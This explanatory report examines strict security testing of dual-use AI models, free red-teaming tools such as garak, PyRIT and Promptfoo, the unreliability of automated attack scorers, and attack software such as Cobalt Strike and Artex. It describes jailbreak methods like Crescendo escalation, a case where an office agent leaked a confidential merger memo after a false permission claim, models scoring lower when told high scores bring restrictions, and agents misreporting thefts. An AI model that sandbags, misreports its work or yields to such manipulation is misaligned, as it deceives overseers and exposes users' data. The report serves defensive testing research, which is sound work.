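# Strict security testing of dual-use AI models and open access to testing tools for startups and researchers

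## Why strict testing and open access can conflict

AI models can write software, search it for flaws and answer laboratory questions, skills that can protect or harm people. Developers, governments and outside specialists therefore test models for dangerous behaviour before and after release. A strict test imitates a capable and patient attacker. This usually requires working attacks, unpublished questions and a version of the model with its protections turned down. Startups and university researchers want these things too, some to test AI models and others to protect ordinary software. Sharing the material widely may equip attackers or spoil the test, but withholding it leaves the testing of a powerful technology to a few companies and government institutes.

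### What the terms mean

A model, tool or piece of information is *dual-use* when it is useful for both protection and harm. In the final of the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, a US contest, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A list of such flaws could help the software's owner fix them or help an attacker break in.

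*Safeguards* are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring meant to keep a model from giving harmful help. Examples include a chatbot's refusal to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen and a separate program that blocks the answer. A model with safeguards still counts as dual-use under NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency. The draft describes safeguards as often brittle, because a model that declines a harmful request will often comply once somebody rewords the request or adds text to it.

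*Red-teaming* means attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures before others do. A red team might spend a week rewording a forbidden request until the model answers. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as break into a remote server the testers have set up as a target. Red-teaming often shows whether a model's safeguards hold, while a capability evaluation shows what an attacker would gain if they failed. NIST therefore suggests testing a model with and without its safeguards.

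The result depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. NIST advises evaluators to adjust the prompts, add supporting software, retrain the model where useful, and then allow for any gap between their own effort and the effort an attacker could make. Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten plainly worded hacking tasks, sees it fail them all and reports no danger. An attacker who supplies better tools and allows a thousand attempts may still use the model to break into a system. In that case, the evaluator's report was a *false negative*, meaning it missed a real danger.

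False negatives can have causes other than poor elicitation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points to limited access, limited information and short deadlines, and notes that a commercial product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do. The model's own behaviour can also mislead testers. In some experiments described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions.

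*AI assurance* means producing evidence, often through an outside party, that an AI system meets stated claims or standards. For example, a hospital might ask an independent firm to confirm a supplier's claim that a chatbot never reveals patient records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes AI auditing as still immature, with open questions about how to scope, perform and report audits.

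### What a tester needs

No single test needs everything in the table below. A multiple-choice test needs little more than a model and a harness, whereas a study of whether novices can follow a model's laboratory advice needs people, premises and materials.

| Need | Purpose | Why it may be hard to get |
|---|---|---|
| Test harness | Software that sends tasks or attacks to a model and scores the answers | Good software needs upkeep, and a beginner needs skill to use it well |
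| Attack prompts | Requests worded to get past safeguards | The same words work for an attacker |
| Test questions | Tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers | Developers can train models on published questions |
| Test range | A closed computer network in which a model can attack without harming anyone | It takes money and skill to build and to seal off |
| Permissive model | A version with weaker safeguards, which shows more of what the model can do | The developer decides who gets it |
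| Access to the model under test | Anything from reading its answers to inspecting and retraining it | Deeper access exposes trade secrets |
| Money | Computing, staff and outside experts | Small firms and university groups have little |
| Legal permission | Protection from lawsuits, prosecution and account bans | A developer's terms of service may forbid the attack |

Several of these rows change for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Researchers and attackers can both inspect such a model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards without asking the developer, who cannot monitor what they do with it.

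### Testing a model and testing with a model

People use "AI security testing" for two activities that should be distinguished: testing an AI model and using one to test something else. Google's AI agent Big Sleep did the second when it found a serious memory flaw in a widely used database engine.

A permissive cyber model, one with weaker safeguards against hacking requests, can be both a testing tool and the subject of a test. A security company may use it to look for holes in a client's network. An evaluator from outside the developer may run the same version on a test range to measure how much it could help an attacker. The company needs steady use of the model on real systems whose owners have agreed, while the evaluator may ask to see internals that the company has no use for. A developer's terms can therefore allow defensive work with the permissive version but forbid testing of the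 model itself.

In practice, the skills needed to test AI models and conventional software overlap. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that most AI products consist of a model inside many layers of ordinary software, and that attackers target the weakest part, whether that is the model or the software around it. On that view, a team that attacks only the model has not tested the product, and a startup needs conventional hacking tools as well as AI ones to test it properly.

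### How wider access could weaken a test

The most obvious worry is that test material helps attackers. An outsider who can retrain a model and study its filters learns how to get round them. Charnock and colleagues accept that this knowledge could leak and that, in an extreme case, a malicious evaluator could use a permissive model to mount a cyberattack, but they judge that technical, legal and physical controls can probably contain these risks. How much a leak matters also depends on whether anybody can repair the flaw. Programmers can often fix a conventional software flaw with a small change to the code, as Sinha and colleagues note, but image-recognition models remain vulnerable to doctored pictures after more than a decade of research. An attack on a model may therefore stay useful long after publication, and the test that revealed it could help cause the harm it was meant to prevent,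 even though the test's score would still be accurate.

Published test questions raise a different problem because developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. In its draft, NIST asks developers to avoid overlap between training data and test data and to measure any that remains. In a capability evaluation, a model trained on the questions scores too high and looks more dangerous than it is. In a test of safeguards, a model that has learned to refuse the exact prompts looks safer than it is, and a reworded prompt may still get through. The second error is more worrying because it is a false negative. A hidden test set, which testers keep from developers and the public, guards against both errors but also prevents outsiders from checking the quality of the questions.

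Wider access can also lead customers to mistake a superficial test for a strict one. Anyone with a free harness and a list of prompts can produce a report, and a customer may not know how little it covers. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teams, found that organisations with regulatory duties often do only the minimum that an outside authority demands, and gives lists of sensitive keywords as an example. There is no common standard that would show the difference between a superficial test and a strict one. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports a lack of agreement on the scope, structure and assessment criteria of red teaming, and a concern that some of it is done for show.

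NIST recommends starting with inexpensive automated tests and moving to costly ones if the results are unclear or suggest a risk. The reasoning is that a model that fails at something easier than the real attack is unlikely to manage the attack, but this holds only if the task really is easier and the tester has tried hard to elicit success. Passing an easy test is much weaker evidence that a model can carry out the real attack. One AI system placed in the top 3% in picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level hacking contest, but solved nothing in the professional contest PlaidCTF.

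### What keeps small testers out

Lack of permission is a barrier even for fully equipped testers. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), covers the policies of seven leading generative AI developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. The brief describes terms of service that prohibited safety research and companies that suspended researchers who reported flaws. It proposes a safe harbour, a promise not to punish testing in good faith.

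More realistic tests cost more. Computing time is the smaller part of the cost when a test needs specialists to mark the answers, or volunteers to carry out laboratory procedures over a long period. The developer also bears costs, because its staff must supervise outside evaluators and secure whatever they see.

Skilled testers are scarce, and more money only partly solves the shortage. A team testing for biological misuse may need virologists, and one testing for harm to users' mental health may need psychologists. Better software can help with routine work, but in September 2025 Sinha and colleagues found that the open tools for AI red-teaming were largely research code, often without regular maintenance and seldom suited to testing at commercial scale.

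*Secrecy* affects even rich and skilled testers. Governments guard information about chemical and biological weapons, so an evaluator may not know which questions would reveal a real danger. Developers withhold details of their training data, and Stanford HAI objects that developers have not released their internal evaluations in a reproducible form.

Lowering one of these barriers may not lower the others. For example, free software does not help a researcher whose account the developer has closed, and a grant does not provide access to classified knowledge.

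### The case for restriction and the case for openness

People who favour restriction reason roughly as follows:

1. Some test material gives attackers help that they could not easily get elsewhere.
2. Nobody can recall a prompt list, a question set or a model once others have copied it.
3. A developer cannot reliably tell a defender from an attacker by the request alone.
4. Test questions lose their value once developers can train models on them.
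5. A small number of trusted testers can find most of the failures that matter.

Sensitive material should therefore go only to people who pass a check of identity, purpose and security, an arrangement known as *vetted access*.

The case for openness starts elsewhere:

1. A large and varied group of testers finds failures that a small group misses.
2. Developers who choose their own testers have a reason to choose lenient ones.
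3. A result deserves trust only if somebody independent can repeat the test.
4. Determined attackers already have comparable material, so restriction mostly burdens defenders.
5. Defenders gain more than attackers do from shared tools.

On this view testers should get the material by default, and whoever wants to withhold something should have to show the danger.

Researchers could check several of these premises against evidence. Asking whether test material gives attackers new help amounts to asking whether they already have something equivalent. NIST's draft uses the term *marginal risk* for the risk that a model adds to what existing tools already make possible. An uplift study can estimate this risk by comparing people who attempt a task with and without the material. The results will differ by type of material and will become outdated. Casper and colleagues put open-weight models 3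 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a capability worth guarding now may be freely available within a year.

The claim about training on published questions is simpler to test. A developer could compare a model's scores on published questions with its scores on hidden ones of the same difficulty. To find out whether a few trusted testers are enough, a developer could give the same model to a small group and a large one and count the serious failures that only the large group found. A developer could also count the honest applicants its vetting turned away. The attackers it let in are harder to count, because the developer can identify them only if somebody notices the misuse.

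The claim that shared tools favour defenders is much harder to test. Sinha and colleagues make it for Metasploit and Kali Linux, two popular collections of hacking tools, though they concede that criminals use them too. They argue, plausibly, that the tools make finding flaws repeatable and efficient, but they do not compare the number of flaws repaired with the number of attacks. That comparison would be difficult to interpret anyway, because a rise in recorded attacks may come from better detection, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

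The premise about recall needs no experiment for files, but it does not apply to a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can close an account at any time. Other premises are only partly factual. Records can show whether developers have favoured lenient testers, but not how much independence the public should demand from testers. Two people who agreed on every measurement could still disagree about how many otherwise undetected flaws would have to be found to justify the risk of one leaked attack.

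## Free red-teaming software: Dioptra, Inspect, garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo

Governments and companies now give away test harnesses, so even testers with few resources can have one. On 26 July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released Dioptra, a free platform for measuring how attacks affect an AI model. NIST's announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* (2024), lists "small to medium-sized businesses" among those who could use Dioptra to check a developer's claims.

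Dioptra measures how much a model's performance drops under attack. If a model correctly identifies 95% of road signs in clean photographs but 60% in doctored ones, the attack has lowered its accuracy by 35 percentage points. NIST gives the example of an attack on the training data that makes a model mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. According to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, an unfinished version of Dioptra had existed since 2022, and the July 2024 release added a web interface and a record of every element of an experiment, so that others can repeat it.

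NIST still maintains the platform and released version 1.1.0 on 19 February 2026, according to PyPI's *recent updates for dioptra-platform* (2026). The project page, NIST's *Dioptra*, suggests it for auditors, buyers of AI systems and red teams. Users can log in, but controls over what each user may do are still "coming soon". Someone also has to set up and run a small server. The ready-made components are for PyTorch and TensorFlow, two libraries for building and running models, so Dioptra probably suits a firm that has trained its own image classifier better than one that rents a chatbot from a large developer. There is little evidence that small businesses use it. OECD's *Dioptra*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, listed no use cases in April 2026, although the catalogue relies on users to submit them. NIST has since opened a separate programme that tests models on data their developers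 have not seen, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026).

### How the other four tools work

A firm that wants to test a chatbot will probably find the other four tools more useful. A shop, for example, may need to check that its chatbot never reveals one customer's address to another. The four differ mainly in where their attacks come from and how long each attack lasts.

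garak, a scanner from the chip maker NVIDIA, relies mostly on prepared prompts. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counts 33 categories of them. One category rewords harmful requests in different grammatical tenses. Some of garak's scorers look for keywords, such as the usual phrases of a refusal, and others are trained classifiers. Prepared prompts are cheap, and a tester can repeat them exactly after every change to the chatbot. But their authors knew nothing about the shop, so a scan may never ask for a customer's address.

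Microsoft's PyRIT can run attacks that span several messages. In an attack called Crescendo, one model starts with harmless questions and moves step by step towards the forbidden request, using each reply to choose its next message. The chatbot might first explain how deliveries work, then confirm a town and finally give the street. PyRIT can also work with audio, images and video, according to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which is useful for testing chatbots that accept more than text. A second model scores the answers and gives reasons that the tester can check, according to *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024).

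Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is more a framework for building evaluations than a collection of attacks. The tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a scorer. The procedure can give the model tools inside a sealed container, so Inspect is suitable for testing agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. If the chatbot can change orders, a tester could build a mock shop, have a fake customer ask for somebody else's parcel, and check whether the delivery address in the database changed.

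Promptfoo writes attacks for a particular application. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes plugins, which each generate one type of malicious request, and strategies, which determine how to deliver the requests. A model writes the requests from the tester's description of the chatbot, so one may well ask for an address the way a customer would. A model also scores the answers. The tools overlap, since garak has some model-based scorers and Promptfoo can hold long conversations too.

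### A startup tests its chatbot

Suppose a five-person startup sells such a chatbot to online shops. It can look up and cancel orders. Nobody on the team specialises in security, so they choose Promptfoo and follow the steps in its *Getting started*.

They begin by describing the chatbot's purpose, including who its users are, which orders those users may see and which actions they may take. The description guides the attacks and the scoring, so a paragraph on who may cancel which orders would produce a stronger test than the words "shopping assistant". Then they connect Promptfoo to the chatbot, preferably a copy with invented customers, because a successful attack on the live system might cancel a real order.

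Next they choose plugins from the list in Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*. Obvious choices for a shop are those that test for unauthorised access to data, extraction of the chatbot's hidden instructions, and malicious commands buried in text that the chatbot reads. The team chooses 20 plugins and keeps the default of five tests for each, which makes 100 requests. They add two strategies that rewrite a request to get past refusals. An example Promptfoo file on DagsHub, a site for sharing machine-learning projects, gives the total number of probes as tests × plugins × (1 + strategies), so the scan has 5 × 20 × 3 = 300 probes.

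One command generates the attacks, sends them and saves the answers. Promptfoo's price list, *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*, defines a probe as a single request to the chatbot and offers 10,000 free probes a month, enough for 33 scans of this size. Long conversations use up the allowance faster because each message counts as a probe.

The report groups the failures by type and severity, suggests repairs and shows the request and answer behind each verdict. The team should read every failure, in case the scorer mistook a refusal for a leak, and a sample of the passes, in case the scorer missed a leak. They should also exclude probes that produced errors. Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, part of the documentation for another toolkit, leaves such attacks out of the success rate because they don't test the defences. If the chatbot crashed on 60 of the 300 probes, the team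 has tested it only 240 times. After a repair, they should rerun the failed probes, as Strands Agents' *Red teaming* recommends, and add reworded versions.

### What 300 clean probes prove

Suppose the scan finds no failures. If the chatbot fails on a proportion *p* of such probes, and the probes are independent, the chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a result would have only a 5% chance:

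*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of probes gives almost the same answer. At 100,000 conversations a day, a failure rate of 1% means up to 1,000 failures a day.

That figure assumes that every conversation is an attack like the probes. If only one in a hundred is, the bound falls to ten failures a day. To show that at most one attack in 100,000 succeeds, the team would need about 300,000 probes without a failure, which would take 30 months on Promptfoo's free allowance.

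The 300 probes are not independent either, because they are 100 requests in three versions each, and a chatbot that refuses one version is more likely to refuse the others. If the extra versions added no information, the team would effectively have only 100 tests, and the bound would be about 3%, or 3,000 failures a day.

Even a correct bound covers only attacks like those in the scan. A trick that the probes did not include might still work every time. Attackers do not pick at random from Promptfoo's list, and they can run the same free software to find out what it misses.

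A clean result is also useful only if the scorer recognises failures. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) describes an extreme case from outside AI red-teaming, in which a program for catching blank screens flagged none of 90 screens that people had labelled blank. By the same arithmetic, the program could catch at most 3.3% of blank screens, so its clean reports were almost worthless.

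### How often the scorer is wrong

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models. It scored each answer twice, once with garak's default scorers, which mostly follow fixed rules, and once with a general language model. The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 categories, and on more than half of them in six of those categories.

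The researchers used another language model as a referee to estimate which verdicts were right. garak's default scorers matched the referee 72% of the time, and the general model matched it 89% of the time. The referee matched one of the researchers on 93% of 200 answers. The 89% is probably somewhat too high, because two language models may make the same mistakes. The weakness of the default scorers is harder to dispute, since they matched the referee on only 2% of answers in a category of misleading claims. They still did better than the general model in four categories. Replacing all the default scorers added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15, so price is no obstacle here, though long agent tests can cost far more.

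*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight scorers to the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models. People had labelled 48 of the answers as successful attacks. The table gives the errors of four of the scorers and the resulting success rates.

| Scorer | Real successes missed | False successes added | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.6% |
| Keyword matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
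| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI's moderation filter came fairly close to the right total but caught only 13 of the 48 real successes. A startup that looked only at totals would have trusted it. The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff. When a model graded the answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% counting grades of 3 and above, and 1.3% counting only the top grade.

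Some scorers overstate the success of attacks and others understate it, so a tester cannot simply adjust the result up or down. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit using 6,442 human-checked answers, found that automated judges considerably overstated the success of attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared three general language models with human verdicts on 596 answers and found that the models caught only 6% to 65% of successful attacks. Adding harmless text around an unchanged harmful answer reversed these models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases.

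Missed failures matter more to the startup because they appear in the report as passes. If its scorer catches 65% of failures, 300 probes with no detected failures leave an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.5% instead of 1%. If it catches 6%, the bound is about 17%.

The choice of scorer can change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based scorer. With ChatGPT as the scorer, the rates were 64% and 36%.

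People can label answers more reliably than scorers can, but few startups have the resources to read thousands of them. It takes less work to run several scorers and read only the answers on which they disagree. The eight scorers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 answers, and those 112 contained 39 of the 48 real attack successes. This method would still miss successful attacks that every scorer overlooked.

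### Skill and attacks that adapt

According to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, a PyRIT user has to know which attacks suit the target and how to configure and combine the components that transform prompts. The paper contrasts PyRIT and garak with an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language, and stressing the difficulty helps its case for that agent. But Promptfoo similarly advises users of its own product that a good description of the application will significantly improve the tests and the scoring. Both sources describe how the software works, so a startup can't use them to estimate how many more failures an expert would find.

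Skill also affects the scoring. Promptfoo accepts written guidance that overrides its default criteria. In one of its examples, the guidance passes answers that name investment funds and fails only specific investment advice. An expert can use such guidance to remove false alarms, but a careless or dishonest tester could remove real failures. The final success rate would look the same in both cases, so a customer should ask for the configuration file along with the report.

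Attacks that adapt to the chatbot's replies are harder to withstand than fixed prompts. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for comparing testing tools. The benchmark contains 46 attack scenarios in ten open-source agent applications and works with Promptfoo, PyRIT and two similar tools, DeepTeam and Dreadnode. The researchers have reported results only for Promptfoo, in two scenarios.

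In one scenario, an office assistant called Morty could consult a private agent that held a confidential memo about a merger. Promptfoo played an ordinary employee and could send five messages. Morty refused the first request because the memo was for management only, so a scan that stopped after one message would have recorded a pass. Morty kept asking for proof of permission, but when Promptfoo claimed in the fourth message that the project lead had given permission, Morty accepted the claim without checking. After the fifth message, Morty fetched the bid ceiling, the deadline and the name of a contact and posted them in the group chat.

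In the other scenario, Promptfoo sent a coding agent ten messages and failed to obtain the secret key. It got the agent to run a harmless login check, then used the resulting error as a pretext to request the key. Zhou and colleagues searched the agent's replies and records for the key instead of relying on Promptfoo's verdict. They caution that the agent may still be insecure, since the result shows only that Promptfoo failed to demonstrate the attack under these conditions. Two scenarios are far too few to estimate how often adaptive attacks succeed, but they show that refusing the first message is weak evidence that a model will refuse the fifth.

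### Who owns the free tools

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents in businesses. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) reported that the price is unknown. Promptfoo had been an independent company since 2024. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the software. By April 2026 the code repository described Promptfoo as part of OpenAI.

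The code has stayed free under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy, change and sell it. In September 2026 the free plan still included vulnerability scanning, connections to every supported model provider and the 10,000 monthly probes. Higher limits, continuous monitoring and attack profiles tailored to an organisation cost extra. Promptfoo says it limits free probes because some plugins need computing power to write and score attacks. A group that developed its own version of the code would therefore have to find models for that work. It would also have to keep adding attacks as the old ones stopped working.

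OpenAI promised to continue building the open-source project, and Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep supporting a diverse range of models. Neither promise specifies a duration or a minimum level of maintenance. TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier* describes OpenAI's public commitments as limited but important for current users.

The purchase creates a conflict of interest, because OpenAI now owns a tool used to compare its models with competitors' models. It could favour its own models without falsifying scores, for example by putting more work into attacks that those models already resist. That possibility is a reason for caution even if OpenAI never acts on it. Promptfoo also uses an OpenAI model to generate attacks by default, though testers can choose another, as Zhou and colleagues did.

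Conflicts of this kind are common among testing tools. Microsoft, which maintains PyRIT, and NVIDIA, which maintains garak, both sell AI products. Security firms have bought testing startups too. Cisco announced its purchase of Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks announced its purchase of Protect AI in 2025. These firms may have the opposite incentive, because they sell protective software and benefit when a test finds problems for it to fix. Inspect and Dioptra come from government bodies, which have no competing product to sell. A startup that wants to convince a sceptical customer could run two tools with different owners, use a scorer from a third company, and give the customer the saved answers to score again.

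## Attack tools that reached criminals: Cobalt Strike and open AI hacking software

garak and Promptfoo attack AI models. Penetration testers need software that attacks computer networks, which they break into with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Sharing this software carries a more obvious risk, because a criminal can aim it at a victim without changing it. One well-known example, Cobalt Strike, is a commercial product. Testers use it after the first break-in, to control the machines they have reached and move on to others as a real intruder would.

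### A restricted product that leaked

Fortra, the US company that sells Cobalt Strike, screens customers before it grants a licence, and US export controls apply to the sale. Screening can stop a known criminal from buying a licence, but a legitimate customer's copy can still leak. Criminals need only one leaked copy, because they can alter it to run without a valid licence and pass on the *cracked* version.

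Criminals mostly used old copies of Cobalt Strike. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes "cracked, legacy copies" that helped criminals spread malware, including ransomware. The UK's National Crime Agency links illicit versions to some of the biggest cyber incidents of recent years and to investigations into Ryuk, Trickbot and Conti, three well-known malware families.

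On 6 April 2023 Microsoft, together with Fortra and Health-ISAC, a body through which health organisations share warnings about attacks, announced legal and technical action against these copies. Police followed with Operation Morpheus from 24 to 28 June 2024. They flagged 690 internet addresses in 27 countries to the companies hosting them, according to the Europol announcement on the Cobalt Strike website. By the end of the week 593, or 86%, were offline.

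In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies observed in use had fallen by 80% over two years (Infosecurity Magazine, *Number of Unauthorized Cobalt Strike Copies Plummets 80%*). The campaign had also shut down more than 200 malicious domains, according to ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow*. Fortra adds in *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) that the time between finding a malicious server and removing it, which it calls "dwell time", had dropped to less than a week in the US. It credits automated takedown notices sent to hosting companies.

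These figures measure copies and servers, not attacks. Fortra's count also falls when attackers hide copies better or switch to another tool, and Fortra has a commercial reason to report success. Still, an 80% fall suggests that the campaign made Cobalt Strike considerably harder for criminals to use. Nobody could recall the leaked files, but companies and police could keep removing the servers that ran them. The licence probably helped, because an unlicensed copy infringes Fortra's copyright even if nobody can prove it was used in an attack.

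### Open software that attacks with AI

Since 2025, programmers have published free frameworks that connect a language model to conventional hacking tools. The user enters a target and a goal, and the model selects a tool, processes the output and selects the next step. Nobody screens the users, and the licence usually allows copying, so the programmers have no equivalent of Fortra's copyright claim. The evidence of misuse varies greatly between frameworks.

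| Software | Published | Documented use by attackers | Claim, inference or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HexStrike AI | 2025 | A suspected China-linked group used it against two organisations in East Asia | Forum users said they had exploited new Citrix flaws with it |
| Villager | July 2025 | No named victim | Criminals will adopt it as they adopted Cobalt Strike |
| CyberStrikeAI | November 2025 | A campaign against Fortinet firewalls, and activity against targets in Japan | The developer has ties to the Chinese government |
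| Artex | July 2026 | Several criminal and state-linked campaigns | Fully autonomous, stealthy attacks will follow within months |

Within hours of HexStrike AI's release, the security company Check Point found "dark web chatter" about it. Forum users claimed that the software had cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from days to under ten minutes. The Hacker News (2025) reported that some of them also offered apparently vulnerable systems to others. Such posts are weak evidence, since people who sell access to hacked systems have a reason to boast. Firmer evidence came in May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a suspected China-linked group that used HexStrike and a similar framework, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The activity Google describes is an automated search for weaknesses,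 which falls short of a break-in.

The case against Villager rests on an analogy with Cobalt Strike. In *Cyberspike Villager*, Regalado and Rousseau (2025) of Straiker, a company that sells protection for AI systems, count 10,030 downloads in the tool's first two months and warn that it may follow the same path. The count does not show how many of those downloads were by attackers rather than students, defenders or the researchers themselves. Regalado and Rousseau also found that an earlier product from the same Chinese group contained AsyncRAT, a program attackers often use to control other people's computers. That is a good reason to distrust the group, but it does not show that anybody has attacked a victim with Villager.

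Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports finding the software on a server that had contacted Fortinet firewalls, which links it to a particular campaign. A suspected Russian-speaking attacker ran that campaign, which compromised more than 600 devices in 55 countries, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attacker also used commercial AI services, so it is unclear how much of the damage CyberStrikeAI caused. Team Cymru saw the software at 20 other addresses in early 2026, but running it is not in itself an attack.

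Team Cymru inferred its claim about the Chinese government from the developer's public activity. The developer had shared the tool with a project run by Knownsec, a company that reportedly works for Chinese state security, and had listed an award from a state-run database of software flaws. This may be evidence of the developer's contacts, but it doesn't show who uses the tool. The security company TrendAI analyzed the more recent activity in Japan, as The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports.

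### Artex

The evidence is much stronger for Artex, which an anonymous developer published on 26 July 2026. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) collects findings from several security teams. Since August, Microsoft has seen attackers use Artex to search public code for leaked credentials and enter cloud accounts with the ones that still worked. CrowdStrike attributes attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days to a China-linked group. It has confirmed activity inside nine of them.

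The FBI warned about Artex on 13 November. Attackers had used it against South Korean financial institutions and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people, according to IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026). In the fastest cases, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

Check Point could also see how well the attacks worked, because it found ten misconfigured Artex installations that exposed their full databases. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) summarises what it found. One operator gave the agents 292 objectives in a campaign to steal cryptocurrency. The agents recorded 230 findings, including serious vulnerabilities, but the operator earned nothing. Some agents reported successful thefts after misreading a reply from a payment system. In another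 campaign, an operator obtained more than 300 stolen certificates for signing iPhone apps, three of which passed every validity check. Check Point estimates that the AI models in that operation cost $700 to $1,500. Artex clearly makes attacks cheap, but these cases are weaker evidence that it makes unskilled attackers effective.

The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, 74 days after publishing it and a day after CrowdStrike reported an attack on a South Korean finance company. By then GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies, and rebranded versions were circulating. Check Point later counted 1,608 live control panels on the public internet. Some probably belong to legitimate testers, since companies also use Artex for defence. WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers, now uses it to check its own internet-facing systems.

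Help Net Security observes that Artex is following the path of Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, but much faster. Fortra's screening may have slowed the spread of Cobalt Strike, but Artex is also easier to use and appeared when attackers already had capable AI models. Screening did not keep Cobalt Strike from criminals, though Fortra's continuing control over licences helped it reduce misuse later. The Artex developer gave up that control on the first day and could not get it back by closing the project.

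### The substitution argument

Artex has no AI model of its own, so each user has to connect one. Developers of closed models can refuse to help attackers and can ban them, and some developers reserve their most permissive cyber models for vetted users. The *substitution argument* holds that these limits protect less when attackers can use open-weight models instead:

1. A closed model refuses an attacker's request, or its developer closes the attacker's account.
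2. The attacker switches to an open-weight model that will answer, or retrains one until it does.
3. The attacker therefore loses only the abilities that the closed model has and the open-weight model lacks.

If all three steps hold, limits on closed models prevent only the attacks that need those extra abilities. Defenders who are wrongly excluded lose the same abilities, and unlike attackers, they may have employers or clients who forbid the substitute.

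Check Point observed such a switch among the ten exposed Artex installations, three of which had American models configured. When the safeguards of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 blocked one operator, that operator moved to more permissive Chinese models. This is direct evidence for the second step, but it comes from only one operator and does not show how much weaker the attack became.

Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, provide broader evidence. They work for Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers and other clients. In September 2026, Scale gave six models 1,849 human-written cyber misuse prompts, covering eight kinds of attack capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the answers, recording a violation when an answer was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

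The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts, or about 814 of them. Every closed frontier model had a rate below 16%, and the two best were below 1%, or at most 18 violations each. Oathout and colleagues conclude that when a closed model refuses to explain a basic tool such as a port scanner, which finds the open entry points on a network, it denies help to developers while attackers get theirs elsewhere.

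Scale sells this kind of testing, so it benefits if readers think cyber misuse calls for more testing. The score also depends on an automated judge, and such judges have shown weaknesses in other tests. More fundamentally, the test measured whether models would help, not whether their help would work against a real system. An attacker could also get more than 44%, because each test prompt was a single message, whereas an attacker can rephrase a refused request, continue the conversation or retrain the model to stop refusing.

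The test therefore supports the second step of the argument but does not settle the third. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers using specialised intermediaries and automated account creation to get anonymous access to premium models. They would have little reason to go to this trouble if open-weight models could fully replace closed ones. Some may simply want to avoid the work of running a model themselves, but the effort suggests that closed models still offer them something extra.

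### How far open-weight models lag

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the size of that advantage in July 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

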